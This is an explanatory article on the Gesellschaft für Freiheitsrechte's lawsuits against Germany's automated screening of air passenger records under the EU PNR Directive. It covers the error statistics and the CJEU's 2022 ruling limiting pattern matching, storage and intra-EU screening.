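# The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's lawsuits against automated air passenger screening in Germany

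## How Germany screens air passengers, and who sued

Airlines keep a passenger name record (PNR) for every booking, which includes the traveller's name and contact details, means of payment, baggage information and the names of travel companions. The EU's 2016 PNR Directive (Directive 2016/681) requires member states to collect these records and screen them to fight terrorism and serious crime. Germany implements the Directive through its 2017 Passenger Data Act (Fluggastdatengesetz, FlugDaG), and the Federal Criminal Police Office (Bundeskriminalamt, BKA) runs the screening.

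In May 2019 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF, Society for Civil Rights), a German civil rights organisation, announced lawsuits against this system. It hoped that German judges would refer the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union and that the Court would strike down the Directive. In June 2022, in a Belgian case, the Court left the Directive in force but limited its use, and those limits then governed the German suits.

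The Directive had been in dispute long before that. The claimants' lawyers, Geulen and Klinger (2019), recount in *Complaint and Application for a Temporary Injunction* that the European Commission proposed it in 2011, the European Parliament's civil liberties committee rejected it in 2013 on constitutional grounds, and the plan returned after the Paris attacks of November 2015. German police were already checking some air passengers. Under an older provision of the Federal Police Act, airlines send the Federal Police a short set of identity data, which a computer compares with wanted lists. In 2018 that covered about 17.3 million records, according to *Fluggastdatenspeicherung und Übermittlung an das Bundeskriminalamt*, the federal government's August 2019 answer to a parliamentary question. The Passenger Data Act added a much fuller record, years of storage, and a search for people whom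 no police force was already looking for.

### What a record contains

The Directive lists 19 categories of data, including frequent-flyer details and a free text field for "general information". *Passenger surveillance brought before courts in Germany and Austria* (EDRi, 2019), GFF's own account, adds the IP address used for online check-in. The free text field worried the lawyers most because an airline can type anything into it. A request for a halal or kosher meal, for example, may indicate the passenger's religion. The Act requires the police to delete information on religion, health, political opinion and similar matters immediately, but Geulen and Klinger found nothing in it on how anyone would spot such information in free text.

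Airlines only have to hand over data they collect for their own business, so the records vary considerably. Most airlines do not collect a date of birth. In *Nutzung von Fluggastdaten beim Zoll* (2019), the federal government (Bundesregierung) named the missing birth dates as a main reason its staff had so much work telling real matches from false ones.

### From the airline to the airport

When a passenger books a flight from Brussels to Berlin, the airline sends the passenger's record twice, first between 48 and 24 hours before departure and again after boarding. An airline that fails to do so risks a fine of up to 50,000 euros. The legal recipient is the passenger data unit (Fluggastdatenzentralstelle), an office in the BKA. A different agency, the Federal Office of Administration, owns the computers and processes the data on the unit's behalf and on its instructions.

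The system then compares the record with police databases, a step called database matching. In August 2019 it used two databases: INPOL, the German police information system, and the Schengen Information System, which European states share. It searches for wanted persons by first name, surname and date of birth, and for wanted or lost documents by the document's number, type and nationality. The document check had run continuously only since 4 June 2019.

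Pattern matching is the more contentious part. It uses profiles, set in advance, of how certain kinds of offender travel, including their route, stopovers and length of stay. These profiles are called "pre-determined criteria" in EU law and *Muster* in German law. The legislature's example was the drug courier. If couriers tend to fly in a recognisable way, the computer can pick out other passengers who fly like that, including people with no police record. According to Geulen and Klinger, the system first looks for resemblances to known offenders and then discards records in which other features count against the suspicion. The legislature expected about 0.1% of all records to remain after both steps. With some 170 million passengers a year, the lawyers put that at 170,000 hits.

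None of this was running when GFF went to court. The government told parliament in May 2019, and again that August, that pattern matching would come only with a later stage of the system. The claimants were therefore attacking a power on the statute book, with no record of its use to examine. (The unit has since begun: the members of parliament whose questions prompted Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) describe it as comparing records with wanted notices and patterns.)

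A match that the computer reports is called a technical hit, and it should have no consequences for the passenger until an official has looked at it. Staff at the unit compare the full record with the entry in the wanted list. If they believe both refer to the same person, the match becomes a confirmed hit and they pass it to the Federal Police, who guard the border, or to customs. Neither force can search the passenger database itself. Officers then find the traveller at the airport and take the action specified in the wanted notice, which may be an arrest, an open or covert check, or establishing where the person is. In 2019, staff rejected nearly all technical hits when they compared the records.

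The record stays in the system whether or not it produced a hit. An authority working on a particular case can later ask the unit for a retrospective search of the stored data. By mid-August 2019, German and foreign authorities had made 485 such requests, and the unit had found data in 36 cases. The yield was low partly because the system was still incomplete. It had a technical connection to 32 airlines, and the unit was storing data from 26 of them, for some of their routes. The Act did not require anyone to tell passengers about any of these steps.

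### The rules as enacted

The Directive requires member states to screen flights between the EU and the rest of the world. It also lets them add flights between member states (intra-EU flights), and Germany added all of them, leaving out only domestic flights. The authorities expected 170 million passengers a year and, because each record arrives twice, 340 million data sets. According to Eurostat figures cited by Geulen and Klinger, only about 65 million passengers would be affected without the intra-EU flights. If the two passenger figures are comparable, well over half of the people in the German system were there because Germany chose to include intra-EU flights.

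The Act required the BKA to store every passenger's data for five years. After six months the BKA had to mask the identifying parts of each record, such as the names of the traveller and companions, the payment details and the free text. The Act's term for this is "depersonalisation". The lawyers objected to the word because the BKA can reverse the masking. It can do so when a police force or intelligence service asks and a court approves, or on the order of the BKA's president if the danger is imminent. Up to May 2019 the BKA had masked 133,120 records and unmasked none.

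The Act made the passenger data unit responsible for drafting the patterns, with guidance from the police, customs and intelligence services that would use the results. The unit had to review each pattern with those services and the BKA's own data protection officer at least every six months. The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection, an outside supervisor, had to examine the patterns at least every two years.

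### Why the campaign began in national courts

GFF ran the litigation with epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights organisation, under the campaign name NoPNR. The Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for strategic lawsuits, gave the two groups 86,582 euros, according to its *EU Passenger Name Record Directive*.

The plaintiffs could not challenge the EU directive directly in the EU's own court. An individual can challenge an EU act there only if it concerns that person directly and individually, and this directive is addressed to governments and covers every air passenger. The plaintiffs could sue in national courts, which cannot annul EU law but can pause a case and ask the Court of Justice whether the law is valid. GFF designed its suits to produce such a request, called a reference for a preliminary ruling.

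In the Austrian branch of the challenge, epicenter.works' *Complaint filed against collection of airline passenger data* reports seven complaints to the Austrian data protection authority. The authority rejected them because it had no power to rule on the Directive. epicenter.works then went to the Austrian courts, which paused the case until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the German cases.

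GFF had reason to expect a sympathetic hearing in Luxembourg. In Opinion 1/15 of 26 July 2017 the Court had examined a draft agreement on sending passenger records from the EU to Canada, at the European Parliament's request, and had found it incompatible with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter protect private life and personal data. Geulen & Klinger's *Stellungnahme zu den verbundenen Ersuchen um Vorabentscheidung C-215/20 und C-220/20* (2020), a brief to the Court, lists what the judges had required:

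- The agreement must define the data precisely. A free text field fails that test, and so does a heading that ends in "etc."
- The models and criteria for automated screening must be specific and reliable enough to lead to people under reasonable suspicion.
- An official must check each automated result before it has any adverse effect on the passenger.
- A court or independent body must, as a rule, approve later use of the data in advance.
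- Canada may keep data after a passenger has left only if there is objective evidence that the person poses a risk.
- Data may go on to other countries only if those countries protect it adequately.
- Passengers must learn afterwards if the authorities used their data beyond the automated checks.

Several of these points applied closely to the German Act, which had a free text field, kept everyone's data for five years and gave passengers no notice. But the Opinion was less helpful than the campaign suggested in one respect, because the Court had accepted that airlines could send Canada the records of all passengers, suspected or not, and had objected to what happened to the data afterwards. The claimants nonetheless read the Opinion as ruling out mass processing without specific grounds, and it later mattered a great deal whether they were right.

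### Lufthansa in Cologne, the state in Wiesbaden

GFF's claimants used two routes, one of which was to sue the airline. Several passengers asked the Cologne local court (Amtsgericht) to forbid Deutsche Lufthansa from passing their data to the BKA. EDRi's *CJEU to decide on processing of passenger data under PNR Directive* (2020) names three of them: Kathalijne Buitenweg, a member of the Dutch parliament, the internet activist Kübra Gümüşay and the lawyer Franziska Nedelmann. The Danish justice ministry (Justitsministeriet) followed the cases because Denmark's passenger data law mirrors the Directive. Its *Notat til Folketingets Europaudvalg og Folketingets Retsudvalg om afgivelse af indlæg* (2020) describes one dispute, in which a woman had booked flights from Munich to Ankara and back and asked Lufthansa to withhold her data. Lufthansa refused, and argued in court that her claim was unfounded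 and that she had no legal interest in bringing it. The German state joined the case on Lufthansa's side.

The other lawsuits were against the state itself. They went to the Wiesbaden Administrative Court because the BKA, which represents the Federal Republic in these cases, is based in Wiesbaden.

Emilio De Capitani's complaint is the best documented. De Capitani, an Italian living in Brussels, had headed the secretariat of the European Parliament's civil liberties committee, which voted the Directive down in 2013, after he had retired. He had booked a flight from Brussels to Berlin for 2 November 2019, returning on 5 November, to attend a working meeting with GFF. On 26 March 2019 he asked the BKA to promise not to store, process or pass on his data. The BKA answered on 4 April that it intended to apply the law in force. *Government access to airline PNR data challenged in German courts*,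 published by Papers, Please!, reports that he also told the airline he did not want his data to go to government agencies, and that it replied that it would send them anyway.

His lawyers filed the complaint on 13 May 2019, almost six months before the flight. They asked the court to forbid the processing in advance and to issue a temporary injunction in the meantime. Under German administrative law, people normally have to wait until the state has acted before suing. The lawyers argued that waiting would be useless, since the BKA would have the data at least a day before take-off and might already have shared them abroad. They also asked the court to refer the Directive to the European Court of Justice. They proposed a second referral, to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for the parts of the Act that went beyond the Directive, chiefly its coverage of intra-EU flights.

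The Wiesbaden claimants had sought to stop the BKA from processing their flight data, but they flew and the BKA processed the data before any court ruled. They then demanded that the BKA delete the data, and it refused. The records were still in its system, and under the five-year rule De Capitani's, from a journey in November 2019, would remain there until late 2024. The legal question was almost the same as before: if the Directive and the Act were invalid, the BKA had no legal basis for keeping the data and would have to erase them.

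### The references of 2020

On 20 January 2020, the Cologne court decided to refer its cases to the Court of Justice. Its five questions, listed in eucrim's *Case C-150/20*, concerned the precision of the data list, the lack of distinction between flights and threat levels, the uniform storage period, the safeguards for passengers and the transfer of data outside the EU. The Wiesbaden court followed with two references in the first half of the year and stayed its proceedings until the Court of Justice answered. *German Court Asks CJEU about Compatibility of PNR Legislation* (Wahl, 2020) reports that the Wiesbaden judges compared the system to the blanket retention of telephone and internet data, which the Court of Justice had already rejected. In the intra-EU case, they also asked whether the screening was compatible with free movement within the Union.

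| Case | Referring court | Parties | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-148/20, C-149/20, C-150/20 | Cologne local court | AC, DF and BD v Deutsche Lufthansa | Munich–Ankara and back, in one claimant's case |
| C-215/20 | Wiesbaden Administrative Court | JV v Germany | Frankfurt–Bogotá and Rio de Janeiro–Frankfurt, April and May 2019 |
| C-222/20 | Wiesbaden Administrative Court | OC v Germany | Brussels–Berlin and back, November 2019 |

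The Court uses initials to keep claimants anonymous. OC is evidently De Capitani, because a second Danish note, Justitsministeriet's *Notat til Folketingets Europaudvalg og Folketingets Retsudvalg om afgivelse af indlæg* (2020), describes an Italian citizen in Brussels with exactly his flights. The claimants' brief of September 2020 numbers this case C-220/20, apparently by mistake, since the ministry and eucrim's *Case C-222/20* both give C-222/20.

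C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*, became the leading case rather than any of these five. A Belgian human rights league had brought it against Belgium's passenger data law, and the Belgian Constitutional Court had referred it on 17 October 2019, three months before Cologne acted. GFF's claimants were not parties to it.

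## What the claimants argued, and the error figures in the court file

The Wiesbaden claimants could still put their arguments to the Court of Justice in their own cases. Their lawyers, Geulen & Klinger, did so in a 20-page brief dated 29 September 2020, asking the judges to declare the whole PNR Directive invalid. They attached extracts from a pleading that the German government had filed in Wiesbaden on 9 September 2019, and used the pleading's figures on the system's hits against the government.

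### Why the lawyers called the Directive disproportionate

A law that restricts the Charter rights to private life and data protection must be proportionate to its aim. The lawyers first objected that the system screens everyone without cause. The Directive and the German Act together cover everyone who flies into or out of Germany, on any route and at any time, whether or not anything connects them to a crime. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the Court had struck down an EU directive on storing telephone and internet connection data, partly because it covered everyone in this way. The lawyers thought passenger screening went further because airlines send every record to the police and a computer searches them all, whereas telecom companies had kept the connection data themselves and the police needed a concrete suspicion to see any of it.

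The claimants next objected to the range of crimes the Directive covers, which includes terrorism and a long annex of other offences such as fraud, money laundering, computer crime and product piracy. The draft agreement with Canada had been limited to cross-border crime, but the Directive has no such limit. The lawyers asked when solving a computer crime would ever depend on airline bookings. Their objection is weaker for illegal entry and trafficking in cultural goods, which are also on their list and often involve a journey.

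They also argued that nobody had shown the benefit of the screening. When the Commission proposed the law in 2011, it admitted that the EU had no detailed statistics on whether passenger records helped to prevent or solve serious crime. When it later reviewed the Directive, it offered individual success stories (European Commission, 2020). The lawyers wanted evidence that the police could not have achieved the same results with the shorter identity data airlines already sent. They also wanted evidence that the successes were numerous and serious enough to justify screening everyone, even after counting the harm to people wrongly suspected. They argued that it was not enough that a record might one day help, because wanted people also rent cars, open bank accounts and sign phone contracts, and the same reasoning would let the state collect all of those records too.

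The lawyers concluded that the Directive breached Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter. They also asked the Court to say that the German Act could not stand without the Directive, because the Act would then fall under the EU's general data protection rules for policing, which the Court also interprets in light of the Charter.

The claimants had some official support from the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities. In its response to the Commission's review, the EDPB said these authorities had seen a need to amend the Directive as early as 2018 and had criticised its indiscriminate, long-term storage of data. But the Commission could cite Opinion 1/15, in which the Court had accepted that leaving out certain groups or regions would defeat the purpose of automated screening.

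The lawyers accepted that comparing every passenger with a list of wanted persons might be necessary, at least on flights without passport control, though not using all the data in a booking record. This concession was awkward for De Capitani's case because flights within the Schengen area, such as Brussels to Berlin, normally have no passport control. The German government said screening added most on these flights, because wanted travellers would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

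The lawyers wanted the police to delete a foreign visitor's data once the visitor had left. Germany had objected that it could not reliably tell when visitors had left, since they might travel on and fly home from another EU country. The lawyers proposed matching arrivals with departures in the database and setting an upper limit, for example 90 days, for visitors with no matching departure. The Commission defended keeping data for the full five years, arguing that investigations take a long time and that analysts need years of data to distinguish suspicious travel from normal travel.

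### A suspicion that starts with the computer

The lawyers argued separately against pattern matching, which they considered the worst part of the Directive. When a passenger matches a wanted notice, somebody already had a reason to put that person in the database, but a passenger who matches a pattern may have no such history. The match itself creates the suspicion, which is justified only if people who fit the pattern are likely to be offenders. The lawyers saw this as an affront to human dignity, which Article 1 of the Charter protects, because the system judges how dangerous people are from everyday data with no link to a specific crime.

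The lawyers criticised an example in the Commission's review, passengers "whose luggage does not correspond with the length of the stay and destination". The Commission thought this might point to smuggling or money laundering. The lawyers replied that it made a person's packing habits grounds for suspicion. The sign is weak on its own, since someone with two large suitcases for a weekend may be bringing presents to relatives. But the Commission described patterns as combinations of indicators, such as an unusually long and expensive route or a travel agency that traffickers are known to use. German patterns also always combine several features, according to the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung des Urteils des Europäischen Gerichtshofs zur Anwendung der Flugpassagierdaten-Richtlinie in Deutschland*, an answer to parliament from August 2022. The baggage example is therefore little evidence of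 how accurate a whole pattern would be.

Even a good pattern can flag mostly innocent people if offenders are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one passenger in 100,000 is a drug courier, and that a pattern finds every courier while flagging 0.1% of all passengers, the share the German legislature expected. Out of 170 million passengers, it would flag 170,000, of whom 1,700 would be couriers and the other 168,300, or 99%, would be innocent.

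The second example came from the German government's own pleading. According to the lawyers, the government suggested flights to Turkey as a criterion for finding "foreign fighters" on their way to Syria. The route makes sense geographically, but people of Turkish descent fly between Germany and Turkey more often than others do. The criterion would expose them to more police attention without mentioning ethnicity, which lawyers call indirect discrimination. One of the Cologne claimants had booked such a trip.

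The Directive forbids patterns based on ethnic origin or religion. The Commission added that national systems filter out sensitive data, so nobody can build a pattern on it. These safeguards do not answer the objection, because the route alone can single out the group. The harm would depend on what else the pattern requires, and the lawyers had no real pattern to examine.

They had three further complaints:

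- **Secrecy.** A person wrongly listed in a police database can dispute the entry. Someone who matches a pattern may never learn the criteria, and would otherwise have to prove that they are a poor guide to crime.
- **No permitted error rate.** The Directive sets no limit on the share of false matches. It requires regular reviews of the patterns but no test of their accuracy, so a pattern could stay in use simply because it produced hits.
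- **Weak human review.** An official must check every match individually, but Article 6(5) sets no standard for the check. The lawyers expected officials merely to confirm that the passenger fitted the pattern.

The claimants contrasted the Directive's rules on human review with those in the draft Canadian agreement, which barred Canada from making decisions that seriously harmed a passenger based on automated processing alone. The contrast is weaker than they suggested, because Article 7(6) of the Directive places a similar ban on the authorities that act on the results.

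### From 31.6 million records to 57 arrests

The government's figures run to 14 August 2019 and cover roughly the system's first year.

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Records received | 31,617,068 | |
| Technical hits | 237,643 | 0.75% |
| Confirmed hits | 910 | 0.38% |
| Measures carried out | 514 | 56% |
| Arrests | 57 | 11% |

The lawyers calculated an error rate of 99.6% by subtracting the 910 confirmed hits from the 237,643 technical hits, which leaves 236,733 matches that staff rejected.

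This figure measures how often officials rejected the computer's matches. The passenger data unit does not pass on rejected matches, so the figure does not measure how often the police stopped the wrong person. For most of these passengers, the consequence was that an official read their booking record.

The mistakes that reached the airport are among the 396 confirmed hits that led to no measure. The government acknowledged that some of these passengers were not the wanted person, but gave no number. In other cases officers may not have found the passenger, because the government counted a measure as carried out only if they had. The number of people wrongly suspected could therefore be as high as 396, or 44% of confirmed hits. This number matters much more to passengers than the lawyers' 99.6% error rate, which would rise only to 99.8% if all 396 were mistakes.

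An earlier count had shown 94,098 technical hits and 277 confirmed ones. In May 2019 the federal government blamed the gap mainly on missing dates of birth and denied that it revealed a weakness in the matching software. This explanation also helped the claimants, because Geulen and Klinger had argued in their 2019 complaint that a short set of identity data, including the date of birth, was enough for checking wanted lists, as in the older Federal Police checks. In 2018 those checks produced 14,844 hits from about 17.3 million records. The comparison is rough, because the total includes documents and does not separate serious crime from other offences, but it does not suggest that the longer record is better at finding wanted people.

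The lawyers also calculated that only 0.0002% of the records had led to an arrest or an open check. This understates the yield, because airlines send several records for each passenger. In 2020 the system received 104.6 million records for 30.9 million passengers, or about 3.4 each. At that ratio, the 31.6 million records from 2019 would represent some 9 million passengers, and the share of passengers would be about 0.0007%. The computer also could not yet compare records from every connected route with the databases, so some of the 2019 records could not have produced a hit.

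Most of the 514 measures were unobtrusive. In 381 cases officers established where a person was, and in 65 they carried out a covert check or observation. The rest were the 57 arrests and 11 open checks (10 by the lawyers' count). The government classified 482 of the measures under the Act's serious crime heading, so at most 32 concerned terrorism. It kept no systematic record of what happened next, and could not tell parliament whether the measures had helped to prevent or solve any crime.

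According to *EU PNR directive* (2022), an online news article, the share of technical hits that staff discarded fell from around 98% in 2019 as a whole to 93% in 2020 and 88% in 2021.

None of the 2019 figures covers pattern matching, because it was not yet running. The lawyers argued that if matching against databases led to false suspicions, matching against patterns would too. That may be right, but the 99.6% is poor evidence for it. False database matches usually occur because a passenger is mistaken for someone else, and better birth dates would prevent many of them. They would not prevent false pattern matches, in which the passenger is correctly identified but the inference about them is wrong.

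### The Commission's figures and the case for screening

According to the European Commission, automated processing across the EU marked 0.59% of passengers for further examination in 2019, and the national units passed on the data of 0.11% to other authorities. The figures for 2018 were 0.25% and 0.04%. The Commission concluded that the systems were well targeted and left the vast majority of travellers alone.

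Geulen & Klinger answered that even a small percentage of passengers is a lot of people. With only 100 million passengers, the units would examine 590,000 people further and pass on the data of 110,000. The lawyers inferred that over 80% of the matches had presumably been false, because the units passed on fewer than a fifth of them. They also accused the Commission of circular reasoning because it counted identifying a suspect as a success, although the authorities themselves decide who is a suspect when they write the wanted lists and the patterns. The Commission also stated that human review eliminates false positives, which the German cases of mistaken identity contradicted.

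The Commission warned that the national statistics were not standardised and could not support hard quantitative analysis. The German data support this warning. Assuming 3.4 records per passenger, confirmed hits in Germany came to about 0.01% of passengers, roughly a tenth of the EU rate. The Commission added that investigators usually combine passenger records with other evidence, so it is often impossible to isolate what the records contributed.

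It therefore relied heavily on case studies. In one, a match let police arrest a kidnapping suspect as he arrived from Asia, and his car's navigation system then led them to the victim's body. In another, the records showed that three children were travelling alone, and the man waiting for them turned out to be a convicted sex offender. Stored records also showed that two alleged drug dealers who denied knowing each other had flown together 20 times in two years.

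In the first of two cases involving patterns, officers found 4 kg of heroin on a previously unknown passenger who fitted criteria developed after the arrests of other smugglers. In the second, a pattern picked out a person who might have been travelling to a terrorist training camp, and investigators later confirmed links to a violent extremist group. These cases show that patterns can find people whom a wanted list would miss. But the Commission did not say how many innocent passengers the same patterns had flagged, so the cases do not show whether the method is proportionate.

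The German government made a similar case for patterns. In 2019 it told parliament that they could make customs checks more efficient. In a 2022 answer, it explained that police or customs officers request each pattern in writing, based on the known methods of particular offenders, and that the passenger data unit sometimes refines the pattern with stored passenger data so that fewer people match. In 2020 the patterns produced 1,811 technical hits, compared with 235,889 from the databases. The pattern hits amounted to less than 0.01% of passengers, far below the 0.1% the legislature had expected. The government gave no separate figure for how many of these hits staff confirmed.

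## What the Court of Justice and the German courts decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided *Ligue des droits humains* on 21 June 2022. Thirteen judges heard the case as the Grand Chamber, and 15 governments took part, including Germany's. Belgium lets associations challenge a law directly, as *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains, so the Belgian league did not need to find a passenger to sue on its behalf. Thönnes (2021), a legal researcher who had worked on a similar case for GFF, attended the hearing in July 2021 and described the system as one of the EU's first large-scale uses of predictive policing.

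### A valid Directive, read narrowly

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) left the PNR Directive in force (para. 228), although the judges found "undeniably serious" interferences with private life and data protection, because the system subjects everyone who flies to continuous, untargeted surveillance (para. 111). Someone who flies more than once every five years could have data in the system indefinitely (para. 110). But the judges held that the fight against terrorism and serious crime can justify even serious interferences (para. 122), and that flight bookings alone do not give a full picture of a person's private life (para. 120).

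The CJEU upheld the Directive by applying a rule of interpretation. If an EU law can be read in more than one way, the court prefers the reading that is compatible with the Charter (para. 86). For example, the judges agreed that "general remarks", the heading of the free text field, was too vague because it set no limit on what an airline could send. They then read the heading as covering only the details that follow it in brackets, which all concern unaccompanied minors (paras 134–136). An airline can therefore no longer use that field to pass on a request for a halal meal.

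The judges did this so often that one commentary is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. They also took up some issues on their own initiative, according to *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation*. As a result, any member state that had copied the Directive's five-year storage period into its own law, as Germany had, now had a law that breached the Directive.

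### Five wrong matches out of six

Relying on the Commission's review, the CJEU stated that at least five out of six people whom the systems had identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches when officials checked them (para. 106). That share, about 83%, is slightly too high for 2019, because the Commission's rounded percentages imply 84% for 2018 and 81% for 2019. The judges did not use the 99.6% that the claimants' lawyers had calculated for Germany.

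The judges counted the errors as part of the harm, since each match leads an official to study someone's booking closely. They held that the errors made the system less suitable for its purpose, but not unsuitable, because the screening had already helped to identify dangerous passengers (para. 123).

Almost any system that finds some offenders would pass this test, however many innocent people it flags. The claimants had wanted the CJEU to use figures to weigh the system's successes against the harm to people wrongly suspected. The court did not do so, and it set no maximum error rate. It relied instead on human review, and said that the suitability of the whole system essentially depended on that review (para. 124). The passenger data units must also use their experience with each pattern to reduce false matches as far as possible (para. 201).

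Human review is a better remedy for database matches than for pattern matches. If the computer confuses two people, an official can often settle the matter by comparing their data. When a passenger fits a pattern, there may be no second person to compare them with, so the official has to judge whether the passenger's behaviour is suspicious, which is what the pattern was supposed to show.

### What a lawful pattern must look like

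The CJEU allowed pattern matching, but under conditions that address many of the claimants' complaints. A pattern must target people "who might be reasonably suspected" of terrorism or serious crime (para. 198). The judges did not say how often a pattern must be right to meet this standard. In the earlier illustration, 99% of the people flagged were innocent, so it would be hard to say that a match alone made someone a reasonable suspect.

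The CJEU held that the Directive's ban on patterns based on ethnic origin, religion and similar characteristics also covers indirect discrimination. A neutrally worded criterion is therefore unlawful if it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage (para. 197). After this ruling, the German government's suggestion of using flights to Turkey to find "foreign fighters" would be very difficult to defend if that were the only criterion.

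But the judges also accepted the German government's point at the hearing that patterns may use specific features of how people prepare for and take a flight if police experience links that behaviour to serious crime (para. 199). Choosing a route is such behaviour, so a route to Turkey might be acceptable as one of several features. How many other features would be needed remains open.

Patterns must also include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour, as well as those that count against them (para. 200). The CJEU expected this to make the patterns more reliable. The German system was already designed to discard records in which other features reduced the suspicion, so this condition required little change in Germany.

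The rules on human review are more demanding. Under the judgment:

- Member states must adopt clear and precise rules to guide the officials and keep their practice uniform (para. 205).
- The passenger data unit must give its staff objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns a possible offender and whether the result is discriminatory (para. 206).
- Staff must not pass on a match if their review turns up nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion (para. 204).
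- The unit must document its processing, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful (para. 207).
- If the official and the computer disagree, the police must give preference to the official's result (para. 208).

As written, these rules do not allow the purely formal check that the lawyers had feared, but their effect depends on the criteria each unit writes for its staff.

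The last condition limits what the authorities can keep secret. While they are still handling a case, they need not show the passenger the criteria, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue (para. 210). If the passenger sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk (para. 211).

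The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* takes this to mean that the authorities may have to notify people after a match. That would matter a great deal in Germany, where the Act required no notice. The argument is sensible, since people cannot decide whether to challenge a match they don't know about. But the CJEU did not expressly require notification or say when it should happen. The authorities' duties toward people they have checked covertly are especially unclear.

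### Does the judgment ban machine learning?

The CJEU held that the requirement for "pre-determined" criteria excludes the use of artificial intelligence in self-learning systems ("machine learning") if they can change the assessment, its criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review" (para. 194). Before the judgment, Thönnes had warned that the case could instead lay the legal groundwork for using self-learning algorithms to find suspicious travel patterns.

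Legal scholars disagree about how much this prohibits. On the narrow reading, it covers only systems that keep changing themselves while in use. A passenger data unit could still train a model on old records, lock its settings and have officials examine it before applying it to new passengers, so the criteria would be settled before those passengers' records arrived. The phrase about human intervention supports this reading, because the judges would hardly have needed it if they had meant to ban all machine learning. The Directive also lets units analyse passenger records to create or update criteria (Article 6(2)(c)), and it would be odd if they could never use statistical software for that.

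The broad reading is based on the next paragraph of the judgment, which explains the CJEU's concern (para. 195). Because artificial intelligence is opaque, it may be impossible to understand why a program produced a match. Officials then could not review the match properly, and passengers could not show in court that it was discriminatory. A large neural network may be just as hard to explain after its training has stopped and its settings are fixed, so this reasoning would rule it out too.

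The narrow reading fits the wording of paragraph 194 better. But an opaque model would still be unlawful under it, because the unit must check each match against objective criteria and a judge must be able to examine how the program worked. A short list of travel features that software had found in old records, and that officials could read, test and reject, would be much more likely to be lawful. German patterns, which police or customs officers request in writing, appear to be closer to such a list.

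### Limits on flights, databases, offences and storage

The CJEU rejected the claimants' main argument about flights to and from countries outside the EU. It relied on Opinion 1/15, the ruling on the Canadian agreement that the claimants had cited in their favour. It reasoned that if states left out certain passengers or regions, the screening could miss dangerous people and others could avoid it (paras 161–162).

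They did much better on flights within the EU. A state may screen all of these flights only if it has solid grounds to believe it faces a "genuine and present or foreseeable" terrorist threat. The decision to do so must apply for a limited time, and a court or an independent body must be able to review it (paras 171–172). The ordinary risk of serious crime does not justify screening every flight. Without such a terrorist threat, the state has to select particular routes, travel patterns or airports where there is evidence that screening is needed, and review the selection regularly (para. 174).

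The Belgian league had also argued that screening inside the EU indirectly brought back border controls, according to the CJEU's press release. The judges agreed that such screening could deter people from travelling and therefore restricted free movement (para. 279). This largely answered the Wiesbaden court's question in De Capitani's case.

The CJEU allowed units to match passenger records only against databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have placed under alert (para. 188). Units may not run open-ended searches of passenger records against intelligence files or private databases (para. 184). The two databases that Germany used in 2019, INPOL and the Schengen Information System, can satisfy this rule if the unit searches only the relevant notices. Those searches must also relate to terrorism or serious crime with a link to air travel (para. 191).

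The judges upheld the list of offences, although the claimants had objected to its length. They noted that the Directive's threshold, a maximum sentence of at least three years, could cover some ordinary crimes, and told member states to exclude them (paras 151–152). They also required an objective link between the offence and air travel, which may be indirect (para. 157). This second limit may have little effect, because using a plane to escape prosecution is enough of a link (para. 156), and that could apply to almost any crime if the suspect flees abroad. The authorities may not use the records for any other purpose, such as general intelligence work or controlling illegal immigration (paras 237 and 288).

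The rules on storage changed more. The CJEU allowed the units to keep all passengers' records for six months to look for people who were not previously under suspicion (para. 255). After that, they must delete a passenger's records unless there is objective evidence that the passenger may pose a risk, such as a match that an official has verified. In that case they may keep them for the full five years (paras 257–260).

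A retrospective search now requires new circumstances, because the system has already screened the passenger once (para. 218). Searches over serious crime require reasonable suspicion against the person, while in terrorism cases it is enough that the data could effectively help (para. 220). A court or an independent authority must approve the search in advance, even during the first six months. In justified emergencies the review can come afterwards, but it must follow quickly (paras 223–224). The passenger data unit cannot give this approval because it is too closely connected with the police requesting the data (para. 245).

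### Which demands the judges met

The judges answered questions from Belgium and did not rule on the German claims. The table compares their answers with what GFF's claimants had asked for or objected to.

| Claimants' demand or objection | Result | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the Directive invalid | Refused | 228 |
| Stop screening everyone on flights to and from non-EU countries | Refused | 161–162 |
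| Stop screening everyone on intra-EU flights | Met, except during a terrorist threat | 171–174 |
| Remove the open-ended free text field | Met by a narrow reading | 134–136 |
| Narrow the list of offences | Partly met: the list stands, with a required link to air travel | 151–157 |
| End pattern matching | Refused, but with new conditions | 193–213 |
| Prevent indirect discrimination | Met | 197 |
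| Limit the share of false matches | No numerical limit, only a duty to reduce them | 201 |
| Set standards for human review | Met | 204–208 |
| Let people challenge the patterns | Largely met | 210–211 |
| Delete foreign visitors' data once they leave | Partly met: six months' storage for everyone without signs of risk | 255–260 |

Since the Directive stood, the judges had no need to say whether the German Act could survive without it.

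### The German suits after the judgment

The case went back to the Belgian Constitutional Court in Brussels, which issued *Entscheid Nr. 131/2023* on 12 October 2023. German courts did not have to wait for that decision. The CJEU held that a national court which cannot interpret its own law in line with the Directive must refuse to apply the conflicting parts (para. 293) and may not keep them in force for a transitional period (para. 296). A paper by the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, advised that the authorities might also have to apply the law in line with the judgment before parliament changed it.

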